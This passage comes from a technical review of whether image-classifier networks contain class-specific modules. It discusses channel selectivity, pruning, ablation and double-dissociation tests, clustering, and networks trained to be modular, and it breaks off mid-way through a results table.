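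Scenes can share channels this heavily and still depend on different sets, since twelve channels can form 220 different sets of three. Bau and colleagues describe such an arrangement, in which each scene depends on its own combination of detectors and the combinations overlap. A snow channel, for example, could help the network recognize ski resorts, glaciers and mountain cabins. This differs from all three imaginary networks because the parts correspond to visual features rather than classes. It would also explain how a small share of the channels can be enough for a few classes even when no class has channels of its own.

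The 2.1% in the table is weak evidence that the 20 channels are specific to ski resorts, since almost any 20 channels would probably fail to sort 365 scenes. Testing the same 20 on other single scenes would be more informative. The near-chance accuracy after removal may also overstate the loss. If the network was still classifying pictures into all 365 scenes, a modest fall in the ski-resort score could let a similar scene score higher in most pictures. The network might still have distinguished ski resorts from bedrooms if those had been the only two answers, as in *DRNet*'s sub-tasks.

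These results come from a network with hundreds of classes and may not extend to networks with ten. Doimo and colleagues found that a random fifth of the last hidden layer was enough to classify almost all the CIFAR-10 training images. In the scene classifier, keeping only a random fifth of the channels would typically remove 16 of the 20 that it depends on to recognize ski resorts.

### Whether selective channels matter more

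A dispute about single channels began with Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They gave each channel a score for class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the channel's average response to the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average response to all other classes. The score ranges from 0 for a channel that responds equally to every class to 1 for a channel that responds to only one. A channel that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

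Morcos and colleagues set channels to zero one at a time and found that removing more selective channels did not cause more damage. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43, so removing less selective channels tended to cause more damage. Early layers accounted for most of this correlation, and late layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, highly selective channels were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that selective channels might even be harmful, and that studying them could give a misleading picture of how networks work.

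In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed the result for overall accuracy but also measured accuracy on each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 scene classes, removing a channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

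An average over hundreds of classes can miss such damage, since a loss of 23 points on one scene out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. But the worst-hit of 365 classes will usually show some loss by chance. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of channels, which did less harm to their worst-hit class than single channels did. The more selective a channel was, the more its removal hurt the worst-hit class and the less it hurt overall accuracy, so the two papers' measurements are compatible. A classifier that used the selectivity scores correctly predicted which of the 365 classes would be hit worst for 38% of channels, in networks it had not been trained on.

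Selectivity is nevertheless a poor measure of modularity. Suppose a channel responds equally to five animal classes and never to five vehicle classes. It could belong to a perfect animal module, but its selectivity is only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that the formula undervalues channels with information about many classes. They repeated their analysis with mutual information, which accounts for such information, and got similar results.

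Removing a single channel can also mislead if other channels duplicate it, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out. They avoided this problem by changing selectivity during training. Their networks minimised

classification error − α · average selectivity

so a positive α rewards selective channels and a negative α penalises them. The table shows the effect of penalising them.

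| Network and images | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of 2.5 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of 5 | Fell by 0.5 points |
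| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward lowered it significantly, and a large one reduced it to about 25%.

The penalty could shift selectivity from single channels into combinations of channels instead of reducing it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective under the penalty, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. Class modules made of combinations could therefore have survived in those layers, where they are most likely to exist.

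These experiments show that a network can do without selective channels. They don't rule out that an ordinary network uses the ones it has, and the losses on youth hostels and waterfalls suggest that it does. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity is important for learning during the early epochs. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring. The removals are the better evidence of how a trained network divides up its work, because they test the network as training left it.

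Training methods also affect how much any one channel matters. Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained an AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of that layer's channels at each training step. Removing a single channel then reduced accuracy on any class much less, and fewer channels matched a concept. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's responses during training, also spread information about classes over more channels. ResNets and MobileNetV2 normally use batch normalisation, so their single channels may matter less than AlexNet's.

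### Concepts in pruned networks

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) found that pruning a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did not increase the number of channels that matched a concept, as it might have if pruning left distinct parts. They repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained. Every channel stayed in place, but with fewer weights. Among 2,048 late channels, the number that matched a concept stayed about the same until less than 16.8% of the weights remained, then fell along with accuracy.

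With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the channels that originally had a name still had one, and about 70% of those had the same name as before. So roughly 56% of the named channels kept their original name, even though the network had relearned the task almost from the start. The weights that weren't needed for accuracy therefore weren't needed for nameable channels either, but removing them didn't produce more nameable channels. Frankle and Bau note that removing whole channels might have a different effect.

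A later experiment found that pruning can make a network's concepts less distinct while barely changing its accuracy. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. It scored 84.2% before pruning and 84.0% with 70% of its weights removed. They looked for concepts in *combinations* of channels that recur across image patches, and ranked them by their influence on the network's answer. For parachutes, the top concepts in the full network were bright canopies against the sky, and these largely remained when 10% to 20% of the weights were removed. From 30% onwards, the concepts increasingly mixed parachutes with water, fabric folds and unrelated textures, and at 70% most of them were mixed or irrelevant.

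Suwal and colleagues judged these concepts by eye and for only one class, so their result is much less certain than the counts from ResNet-50. The two findings are compatible, because single channels could keep their concept labels while the combinations that matter for a class change. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) measured whether the pixels that most influence a network's answer lie on the object. Light pruning, which removed 15% of the weights in ResNet18 and 26% in ResNet50, improved both this measure and accuracy. The measure shows which parts of a picture influence the network, but it doesn't show what the channels represent.

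Changes after pruning can also come from the retraining that follows it. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) separated the two effects in a vision transformer by retraining one copy without pruning it. For each class, Zhang measured how well each of the 50 most important neurons in the last block distinguished that class from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.853 in the original network, 0.773 in the copy that was only retrained, and 0.791 in a copy that had lost 70% of its weights before retraining. Retraining alone reduced the score slightly more than pruning and retraining together.

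Zhang also found that pruning made the network sparser and its wiring more modular, but did not separate the parts it used for different classes. After pruning, the weights split more cleanly into clusters, but the set of neurons and other internal values that reproduced the network's decisions about one class did not shrink. It made up 15.0% of the total before pruning and 15.8% after pruning removed 70% of the weights. The sets for different classes also shared about as large a core as before.

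### Channels with several meanings

Network Dissection labels each channel with only its best-matching concept, even if several pass the cut-off. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, Bau and colleagues found one channel that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. Researchers call such channels polysemantic. The label "jet" would be correct for the second channel but would leave out much of what it detects.

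Unrelated concepts often look alike. In 2017, Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's objects and continued training it on scenes. Of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, 117 ended up labelled with a different concept, and one label went from white dogs to waterfalls. For 109 of the 117, the old and new concepts had a similar shape, texture, colour or type of object. A channel's label may therefore describe the most common source of a visual pattern in a particular set of pictures, while the channel responds to the pattern wherever it occurs.

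A channel that responds to several things can still be useful, because the next layer combines many channels. Suppose one channel responds to horses and dogs, and another to dogs and cats. Strong responses from both indicate a dog. The masks for horses and dogs would then share the first channel, and removing it would harm both classes, even if the network processed the two animals separately in every later layer.

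A channel that clearly matches one concept is not necessarily a module either. In the 2020 scene classifier, channels important to many scenes matched concepts better than channels important to one scene or none. A clear match therefore suggests that several classes share the channel, more than that it belongs to a module for one class. A snow channel might still belong to a module for detecting snow, but testing this would mean removing the channel and checking whether the network could still detect other things.

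Bau and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 channels that best matched trees cut the area covered by trees by 53.3%, while buildings and other objects stayed the same. This is good evidence that channels specialise by feature, but almost half of the tree area remained, so other channels must also have contributed to trees.

A network can have modules even if its channels have no clear names. A channel may detect something missing from the list of 1,197 concepts, or a group of channels may do a job together even though none has a clear meaning alone. In 2017, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The number of distinct concepts that matched fell by 80%, so the original channels were much easier to name than random mixtures. But a later layer can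 undo the mixing exactly, which leaves every answer unchanged. Any module in the original network would still be there, spread across mixtures that mostly have no name.

For this reason, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts combinations of neurons as possible units of meaning, along with single channels and features that a second network learns to extract.

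## What fails when a group of channels or weights is removed

Removing one channel at a time can miss work that several channels do together. A module for a class would probably contain many channels or weights, so a more direct test is to remove a whole group and see which abilities fail.

### Face channels and object channels in one network

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) ran this test on a VGG16 trained at once to identify 1,714 people from photographs of their faces and to sort other photographs into 423 object categories. For each task, they picked the 20% of channels in the last convolutional layer (about 102 of 512) whose removal did the most harm.

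In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization* (Miao and Dobs, 2025), removing the face channels cut accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%, and removing the object channels cut accuracy on objects from 52.34% to 21.19%. The network kept about a third of its accuracy on faces and two fifths on objects. Guessing would score below 0.3% on either task, so other channels must have contributed to both.

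Miao and Dobs take the removals as confirmation that each task has its own population of channels. But a double dissociation also requires each removal to spare the other task, and their figures cover only the task that each removal targeted. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, describe the damage from removing the face channels as selective, which is one half of a double dissociation.

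Even a perfect double dissociation here would show only that the two tasks are separate, not that the classes within each task are. All 1,714 people could depend on the same face channels, and the face group would then resemble the imaginary network B, with one core shared by every class. Faces and objects also came from separate photo collections and had separate sets of answers, which may encourage more separation than ten classes from one collection would.

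Miao and Dobs then retrained the network on both tasks while keeping the face channels off, and its accuracy on faces recovered fully. It also recovered with the face and object channels both off. They conclude that the original channels are not strictly necessary. But the network learned a replacement during retraining. If it had already had a complete spare set of face channels, turning off the originals would not have lowered its accuracy by 62 points.

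The way researchers choose a group of channels also matters. Lado and Dobs ranked the same network's channels by four measures of how strongly they respond to faces, and compared these rankings with a ranking by how much damage their removal caused. Even the closest match had a rank correlation of only 0.29 in absolute value. The channels that respond to faces can therefore be quite different from those the network needs to recognise faces. Yet when Lado and Dobs trained new classifiers to identify people from 96 channels, accuracy was similar whichever measure had picked the channels. Several groups therefore contained information about faces, although the original network did not depend on them equally.

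### Weights that only one class needs

Csordás and colleagues looked for modules among individual weights instead of channels. They compare a channel to a wire, because two functions can share a channel while using different weights. In the third layer of their small convolutional network, 64 channels feed 128 others through 73,728 weights. Two classes could use all of these channels without sharing any weights. Weights can therefore form modules even where no channel mask could separate the classes.

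Csordás and colleagues' search works like the one for channel gates, with a penalty for everything that stays on, but it gives each weight its own probability of being on, which starts at 0.9. During the search, each weight is randomly set to either fully on or fully off, because a weight left half on could change what the network computes. At the end, the weights with probabilities above one half form the mask. To set the penalty, they search for a mask for the *full* task, raise the penalty until accuracy starts to drop, and then lower it slightly.

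They applied this to two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a simple one with four convolutional layers and a ResNet-110. The test has three steps:

1. Search for a control mask with images of all ten classes.
2. Leave out one class, such as airplanes, and search again. Keep the control mask in the output layer, so that the connections to the airplane answer survive.
3. Test both masked networks on all ten classes and compare their mistakes.

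This shows whether the weights that are enough to recognise nine classes are also enough for the tenth. In networks B and C they would be, because every class uses the same features and the search would have to keep at least one copy of each. Only network A would fail on the tenth class.

When one class's weights were missing, accuracy on that class fell by 40% to 60% in the simple network, depending on the class, and by almost 100% in ResNet-110. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell little. The results form a double dissociation for every pair of classes, since the absence of either class's weights impaired that class and largely spared the other. This is the strongest evidence so far that ordinary image classifiers contain something specific to each class.

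It probably overstates how much, because the search does more than discard weights that the other nine classes don't need. The images include no airplanes, so "airplane" is always a wrong answer, and the search also favours any mask that lowers the airplane score. The resulting network could still detect airplanes but never score "airplane" high enough to give that answer.

The pattern of mistakes fits both explanations. The network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which Csordás and colleagues attribute to the blue background that all three share. But birds and ships would also be the natural second choices of a network that could no longer answer "airplane". Removing the weights specific to cats improved accuracy on dogs, as one would expect if the network had stopped mistaking dogs for cats. One could check by comparing the airplane scores of different images. If airplanes still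 scored higher than all other images, the network could still tell them apart, and only the cut-off for answering "airplane" would have moved.

The test also can't show whether a class has one part or several. The search starts from the complete network and drops everything that the nine classes don't need, including any backup for the tenth. Each class could have its own weights, with several copies among them. Dropout may produce this arrangement. Removing a class's weights harmed the simple network more when it was trained with dropout, and the losses were roughly 30% to 40% smaller without it. Yet dropout makes single channels matter less, as the removals in the scene classifier showed.

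Another check by Csordás and colleagues does bear on redundancy. They trained ten copies of the simple network without dropout, picked ten random pairs of classes for each copy, and searched twice for a mask for each pair. The two masks had an average overlap (IoU) of 0.93. Two random masks would overlap that much only if each kept more than 96% of the weights, so both searches evidently found the same solution, as they would in A or B but not in C.

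However, every search began with the same probability for every weight, and only the random switching and the order of the images varied. If one copy of a feature were slightly stronger than another, the search might find the stronger copy every time. The overlap of 0.93 is therefore good evidence against interchangeable copies but less good evidence against weaker backups. In the decomposition tests on BERT, changing the starting point greatly changed the masks.

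### Separate weights for the same operation

The recurrent network that learned the same addition twice comes from a set of double-addition experiments by Csordás and colleagues. Given a, b, c and d, a network has to output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair has its own input and output units, but the numbers come from the same range and the operation is the same, so one adder in the middle layers could serve both pairs.

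They presented one pair at a time to make sharing possible in a feedforward network, which processes its input in a single pass. They also trained networks on addition and multiplication, using the *same* input and output units for both operations. The table shows the results of removing all the weights in the mask for one operation. Guessing scores about 1%.

| Network | Tasks | Weights removed | Accuracy on that task | Accuracy on the other task |
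|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Two additions | First addition | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Two additions | Second addition | 21% | 92% |
| Recurrent | Two additions | First addition | 2% | 100% |
| Recurrent | Two additions | Second addition | 2% | 99% |
| Feedforward | Addition and multiplication | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Addition and multiplication | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
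| Recurrent | Addition and multiplication | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| Recurrent | Addition and multiplication | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |

Removing the weights used by one copy of an operation left the other copy working, but two different operations could not be separated as cleanly. Multiplication's mask is much larger than addition's, so removing it would do more damage to the other operation in any case. But removing the smaller addition mask also ruined multiplication in the recurrent network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

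The method can detect sharing when it exists. Another check copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the middle layers. The search then found almost complete sharing in those layers.

The same duplication appeared when a network learned several tasks in sequence. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different way. The network used mostly new weights for each task until it ran short of free ones, although a new first layer could have undone the shuffling and let the later layers work as before. When the search began with a strong preference for the old weights, sharing in the later layers rose significantly, so reuse was possible but did not arise by itself.

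An image classifier could learn one fur detector for cats and another for dogs. Removing either detector would harm only one class, so the network would pass a double dissociation test even though the two detectors did the same thing. The result would be misleading about what the network computes, though that might not matter to someone who wants to delete its ability to recognise cats. Such duplication seems less likely in early layers, because all classes take their input from the same pixels, and may be more likely near the output, where each class has its own unit.

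### Clusters found without class labels

The groups so far came from searches that started from a task or a class. Another approach is to divide the network by its structure first and then ask what each part does. Filan and colleagues showed that trained networks often split into clusters of neurons, with stronger connections within clusters than between them. Hod and colleagues extended this work to test whether the clusters have distinct functions.

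They treat every channel as a point in a graph. The connection between two channels is the total size of the weights that link them or, in a second version, the squared correlation between their responses. An algorithm called spectral clustering then looks for a division that makes this quantity small:

n-cut = ½ · Σ (strength of a cluster's outside connections / strength of all its connections)

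The sum runs over the clusters, of which there are 16 for small networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet. Channels at different depths do different things, so Hod and colleagues split each cluster by layer before comparing each piece with its 19 random groups.

For each piece, they measure how much its removal lowers overall accuracy, and how unevenly the damage falls across classes (the largest loss for any class minus the smallest). They also generate an image that excites the channels in the piece as strongly as possible. A strong response suggests that the channels detect related things. To combine the results, they calculate

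F = −(1/n) · Σ log p

where n is the number of pieces and p is a piece's rank among its random groups, expressed as a fraction. A piece that beats all 19 random groups contributes about 3.7, and F averages 0.98 if the pieces are no different from random groups. The table gives the range of F over four ways of clustering.

| Network | Overall damage | Unevenness across classes | Response to one image |
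|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 1.15–1.56 | 0.97–2.12 | 1.00–2.67 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 0.49–0.70 | 1.72–1.90 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.29–1.42 | 0.92–1.13 | Not measured |

Unusually many clusters were important to accuracy, and in VGG16 the channels within a cluster tended to respond to the same image. But the clusters were rarely specific to a class. Removing a cluster from the ImageNet VGG16 did more damage on average than removing a random group, but the damage was spread more evenly across the classes. Hod and colleagues conclude that clusters specialise by features of the input rather than by class label. This agrees with the results of removing channels from the scene classifier.

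The value of 2.12 for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 is an exception, but it reflects only a minority of clusters. In the same network and clustering, removing a typical cluster caused damage that varied much less across classes than removing a random group did. F gives extra weight to extreme ranks, so a few unusual clusters can raise it on their own. Those few would be good places to look for class modules.

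Redundancy could make a cluster look important. Network C has three features in four copies each, so clustering its channels by correlated responses would group all the copies of a feature together. Removing one such cluster would harm every class, but only 3 of the 495 possible groups of four channels contain all the copies of a feature. Removing the cluster would therefore do far more harm than removing a typical random group, even though the cluster's channels only repeat one another.

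Hod and colleagues offer two arguments against duplicates as the explanation. Clustering by correlation should be better at grouping duplicates, but its clusters were not reliably more important than those found from the weights. They also trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 without dropout or a penalty on large weights, both of which probably encourage redundancy. Removing a typical cluster from this network did about as much damage as removing a random group, or slightly more, whereas in the regularised network it had done less. F for overall damage rose for the two correlation-based clusterings and fell for the two weight-based ones. These results make it unlikely that duplicates account for everything. But Hod and colleagues assumed that the second network had less redundancy and did not measure it, so duplicates could still account for some of the important clusters.

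### Removing combinations of units

If a module is spread over channels that also serve other functions, no clustering of whole channels will isolate it. Saha and colleagues therefore test for modules at three levels of strictness. At the strictest level, every unit belongs to one function or the other. The next level allows rotations, which replace the units with new axes at right angles to one another. The loosest level allows reversible linear transformations that stretch the data by no more than a set limit.

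Suppose one unit carries the sum of a cat signal c and a dog signal d, and another carries their difference, c − d. Silencing either unit damages both signals. But half the sum of the two units is c, and half their difference is d. Setting c to zero and converting back leaves d in the first unit and −d in the second, so the cat signal is gone and the dog signal is intact. Saha and colleagues learn a transformation of this kind, Q, from the network's activity, so that one block of the new coordinates is enough for task A, another is enough for task B, and a third holds everything else. To remove a block, they set it to zero at every time step and convert back with Q⁻¹.

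The study tested this on recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science. It compared two tasks that have no computation in common. One requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other requires judging which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. The study's double dissociation index accounts for both the damage to the target task and the collateral damage to the other.

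The networks differed in their activation function, which turns a unit's input into its response. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, never goes below zero, while tanh outputs values between −1 and 1. In the softplus networks, 74% of units varied mainly with one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

| What the removal targets | Index, softplus networks | Index, tanh networks |
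|---|---|---|
| Single units, sorted by task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated combinations | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Any linear combinations | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The gain in the tanh networks is stronger evidence than finding separate information about the two tasks, because Saha and colleagues intervened in the running network and measured its accuracy on new data.

Part of the increase may come from the search having more freedom. A transformation of a 512-unit layer has 262,144 adjustable numbers, whereas sorting units requires only one choice per unit. More freedom doesn't guarantee a higher score, since the softplus networks scored slightly lower with linear combinations than with rotations. Running the same search on an untrained network would still be a useful control, as it is for masks. The tasks also favour separation, because they have far less in common than cats and dogs do.

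Saha and colleagues separate content (what a picture shows) from style (its colours, textures and artistic manner) in image models. Their evidence comes from retrieval instead of removal. For each test picture, which has 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style, they find the nearest neighbours in each block of coordinates and count how many match. Successful retrieval would show that an observer can separate content from style in the network's activity, but not that the network processes them separately or would keep one after losing the other. Content and style are also not classes, so this result provides little evidence about whether classes such as cats and trucks have their own modules.

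A method like *DRNet* can only turn whole channels on or off, so it would also miss modules made of combinations. In the example above, a device would still need both units to compute the cat signal alone. A network could therefore be modular in this sense even if running one module alone saved no computation.

### How removal can mislead

Double dissociations are evidence for modules only to the extent that other arrangements can't produce them. The best-known counterexample is the network in Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), which lost mainly abstract or mainly concrete words depending on where it was damaged. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, points out that this network was small, with 40 words to learn and ten units in each hidden layer. Random damage to a single pathway could produce either pattern.

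In a small network, one unit can matter so much to a word that it works like a module by itself. Bullinaria suggests checking for this by dividing each unit's contribution to an output by the sum of all the contributions. If the ratio is far below 1 for every unit, losing any one unit can't change the answer. The ratio can exceed 1 because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. In one of his tests, networks with 30 hidden units had many ratios above 1, while networks with 100 had very few.

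As he made networks larger, apparent double dissociations turned into single ones, in which the items the network had learned best were always the last to fail. He estimates that avoiding accidental double dissociations can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. Ordinary image classifiers may not have that many spare units. In the AlexNet trained on scenes, removing one channel lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

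Bullinaria thinks the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about what "module" means, since the two damaged places did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. Under the definition used here, removing a module must leave other jobs nearly intact, so tending to lose more words of one kind is not enough to make either place a module.

Another problem is that a single shared pool of channels can produce an apparent double dissociation when two removals do unequal amounts of damage. Suppose a small removal leaves accuracy at 80% on cats and 60% on dogs, while a large one leaves 20% on cats and 40% on dogs. Accuracy is higher on cats than on dogs after the small removal and lower after the large one. One pool could produce both results if accuracy on cats holds up at first and then falls steeply as more channels are removed. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. Its sign is that accuracy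 on both classes is lower after the large removal than after the small one.

The remedy is to compare the two removals on the same class, rather than two classes after the same removal. Removing the cat group should lower accuracy on cats more than removing the dog group does, and the reverse should hold for dogs. The CIFAR-10 results of Csordás and colleagues meet this condition, because the network failed on each class when that class's weights were removed and stayed nearly as accurate on it otherwise. The published losses for the face and object channels can't show whether they meet it without the accuracy on objects after the face channels are removed and on faces after the object channels are removed.

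Chater, a cognitive scientist, argues that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for discovering modules, but that the effects of damage can still rule out theories. Even a single dissociation can rule out a whole family of models if none of them can reproduce it. In an image classifier, a removal that destroys accuracy on cats but not on dogs would rule out a shared core on which both classes depend equally. It would not show whether the removed part does something unique or duplicates what another part of the network does.

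Redundancy can also prevent a removal test from detecting a module. In the double-addition networks, Csordás and colleagues removed one pair's weights from the middle layers only. When they also pruned the input and output layers down to the weights that the full task needs, the recurrent network scored 16% on that pair and 97% on the other. When they left the input and output layers complete, accuracy was around 90% on both pairs. The complete layers evidently connected to other sub-networks that could do the same addition, so the effect of the removal depended on whether those connections remained. Researchers should therefore report whether a removal test starts from the complete network or from one that a mask has already reduced.

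The opposite error is also possible, because setting a channel to zero can do harm even if the channel carries no information. Suppose a channel outputs 5 on every image. The next layer adds this to a useful signal x, subtracts 4, and turns negative results into zero. With the channel running, the result is x + 1. With the channel set to zero, it is x − 4, which becomes zero for every x up to 4, so the useful signal is lost in that range. Replacing the channel's output with its average, which is also 5, would avoid this. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examined neurons for capital cities that seem to have been a real example of such a constant.

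Csordás and colleagues checked whether their masks push later layers into unfamiliar states like this by masking about half of a network's layers and leaving the others complete. If the mask had changed what the network computes, the masked and complete halves should no longer have worked together. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case, including the simple network on CIFAR-10. Masking the early layers was riskier than masking the late ones, probably because the complete late layers were missing some of their usual inputs. The one clear failure was on double addition, with a very large feedforward network that may have combined several pathways that the mask cut in half.

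This is reassuring about masks that a search selected for preserving accuracy, but it does not extend to removing those same weights or to switching off the face channels in VGG16, where nothing ensures that the remaining signals stay in their normal range. The recovery after retraining is ambiguous for the same reason, because other channels may have learned to recognise faces or later layers may have adjusted to the missing input. Replacing the face channels with their average responses, without retraining, would show how much of the 62-point loss came from losing information about faces.

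## Networks trained to be modular, as a comparison

A removal test or an overlap figure for an ordinary network is hard to interpret without knowing what a modular network would score. Researchers have trained some networks to have modules, and others on tasks with known, separate parts. Testing these networks shows what results to expect when a network should be modular. Testing ordinary networks trained on the same data shows how much of that result also appears in them.

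### Tying channels to classes

*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) assigns the channels of the last convolutional layer to classes during training. Each channel has a gate value between 0 and 1 for every class. In one of every three passes through the training data, the network multiplies each channel's map by the gate for the image's true class, so only the truck channels stay active for a picture of a truck. A penalty pushes each channel towards serving as few classes as possible. The network does not use the gates in the other passes or in testing, so its test outputs do not depend on the images' labels.

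Training for modularity changed accuracy only slightly. A ResNet20 scored 91.92% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.69% after ordinary training. On ImageNet, a ResNet18 scored 67.84%, down from 69.76%. Each CIFAR-10 class ended up with about six mostly exclusive channels out of the 64 in the ResNet20's last layer.

When Liang and colleagues removed the airplane channels from the gated network, it could no longer recognise airplanes. They also removed about the same number of channels from an ordinary ResNet20, choosing the 10% that responded most to airplanes, and it could still recognise airplanes. Only the gated network behaved like the imaginary network A, which has separate channels for each class.

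However, the removal targeted important channels better in the gated network than in the ordinary one. Training had forced the gated network to rely on its airplane channels, but Liang's team picked the ordinary network's channels by how strongly they respond, which Lado and Dobs found to be a poor guide to importance. When Bau and colleagues instead picked channels by how much damage removing them did, an ordinary scene classifier lost most of its ability to recognise the scene in question. Choosing channels this way in both of Liang's networks would make the comparison fairer.

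The gates also constrain only one layer. All the earlier layers could serve every class, with the classes separating just before the output.

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Modularizing while Training*, extended the idea to every convolutional layer. This is the team behind CNNSplitter, which cuts a network into modules after training. They attached a small mask generator to each layer, which reads the incoming maps and decides which channels to run for that image. Training minimises

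classification error + α · (1 − similarity of masks within a class) + β · similarity of masks between classes

The module for a class is the set of channels that run for more than 90% of its training images. The table shows the results alongside the overlap that random sets of the same size would have. SVHN is the house-number dataset.

| Network and images | Accuracy, ordinary → modular training | Channels per module | Overlap between modules | Overlap of random sets |
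|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.29% → 90.86% | 17% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| VGG16, SVHN | 95.84% → 94.74% | 14% | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.39% → 91.59% | 25% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 95.84% → 95.95% | 26% | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The modules share about two to three times as many channels as random sets would, even though training penalised overlap. Part of the excess may come from averaging over layers that keep different fractions of their channels. The rest suggests that classes benefit from common features.

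The modules still overlap much less than those that CNNSplitter cut from ordinary networks. In SimCNN, a plain network similar to VGG16, overlap on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.53 to 0.14. But the modules also shrank from 62% of the channels to 12%, which would lower the overlap expected by chance from 0.45 to 0.06. The smaller modules therefore overlap more relative to chance. A later training method by Ngo and colleagues produced modules with up to 24 times fewer weights and 37 times less overlap than earlier methods, but random sets that were 24 times smaller would also overlap at least 24 times less.

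Qi and colleagues also tested a modular VGG16 on a fraction of its channels. For a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, they combined the two modules, added a new output layer and fine-tuned for a few epochs. Across ten random pairs, the combined modules used 30% of the channels and scored 99.20%, compared with 99.35% for the complete ordinary network. *DRNet* ran 33% of an ordinary VGG16's channels and scored 98.85% on airplanes and trucks, without fine-tuning. For three classes, the modular network used 43% of its channels and the ordinary network in *DRNet* used 50%.

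A network trained to be modular looks much like an ordinary one if we measure only how many channels a sub-task needs. The method of choosing channels can matter more than the training. CNNSplitter's modules used 85% of an ordinary SimCNN's channels for a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, a far larger share than *DRNet* needed in VGG16.

A removal test would be more informative, but Qi and colleagues did not run one. They compared the channels that each network uses for single images and found that the ordinary network uses most of its channels for every class. However, they counted a channel in the ordinary network as used whenever its map contained a nonzero value, and a channel can meet that criterion without affecting the answer.

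### One mask per class, with shared weights

In *Routing the Lottery*, Stefański, Presta and Byra (2026) give each CIFAR-10 class its own mask over the individual weights of a small convolutional network. To find a mask, they train the network briefly to separate one class from the rest, remove the smallest weights, and reset the others to their random starting values. They repeat this until the mask keeps few enough weights. They then train all ten masked networks together, and each network updates only the weights in its mask. A weight in several masks has a single value, which is trained on all of those classes.

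The baseline is an ordinary pruned network that uses one mask for all ten classes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of a class's images that the network accepts and the share of other images that it rejects. The table gives the scores with a quarter of the weights removed.

| Network | Balanced accuracy | Share of the class accepted (recall) | Share of acceptances that are right (precision) |
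|---|---|---|---|
| One mask per class, shared weights | 0.781 | 0.821 | 0.282 |
| One mask for all classes | 0.711 | 0.480 | 0.479 |
| Ten separate networks | 0.712 | 0.701 | 0.233 |

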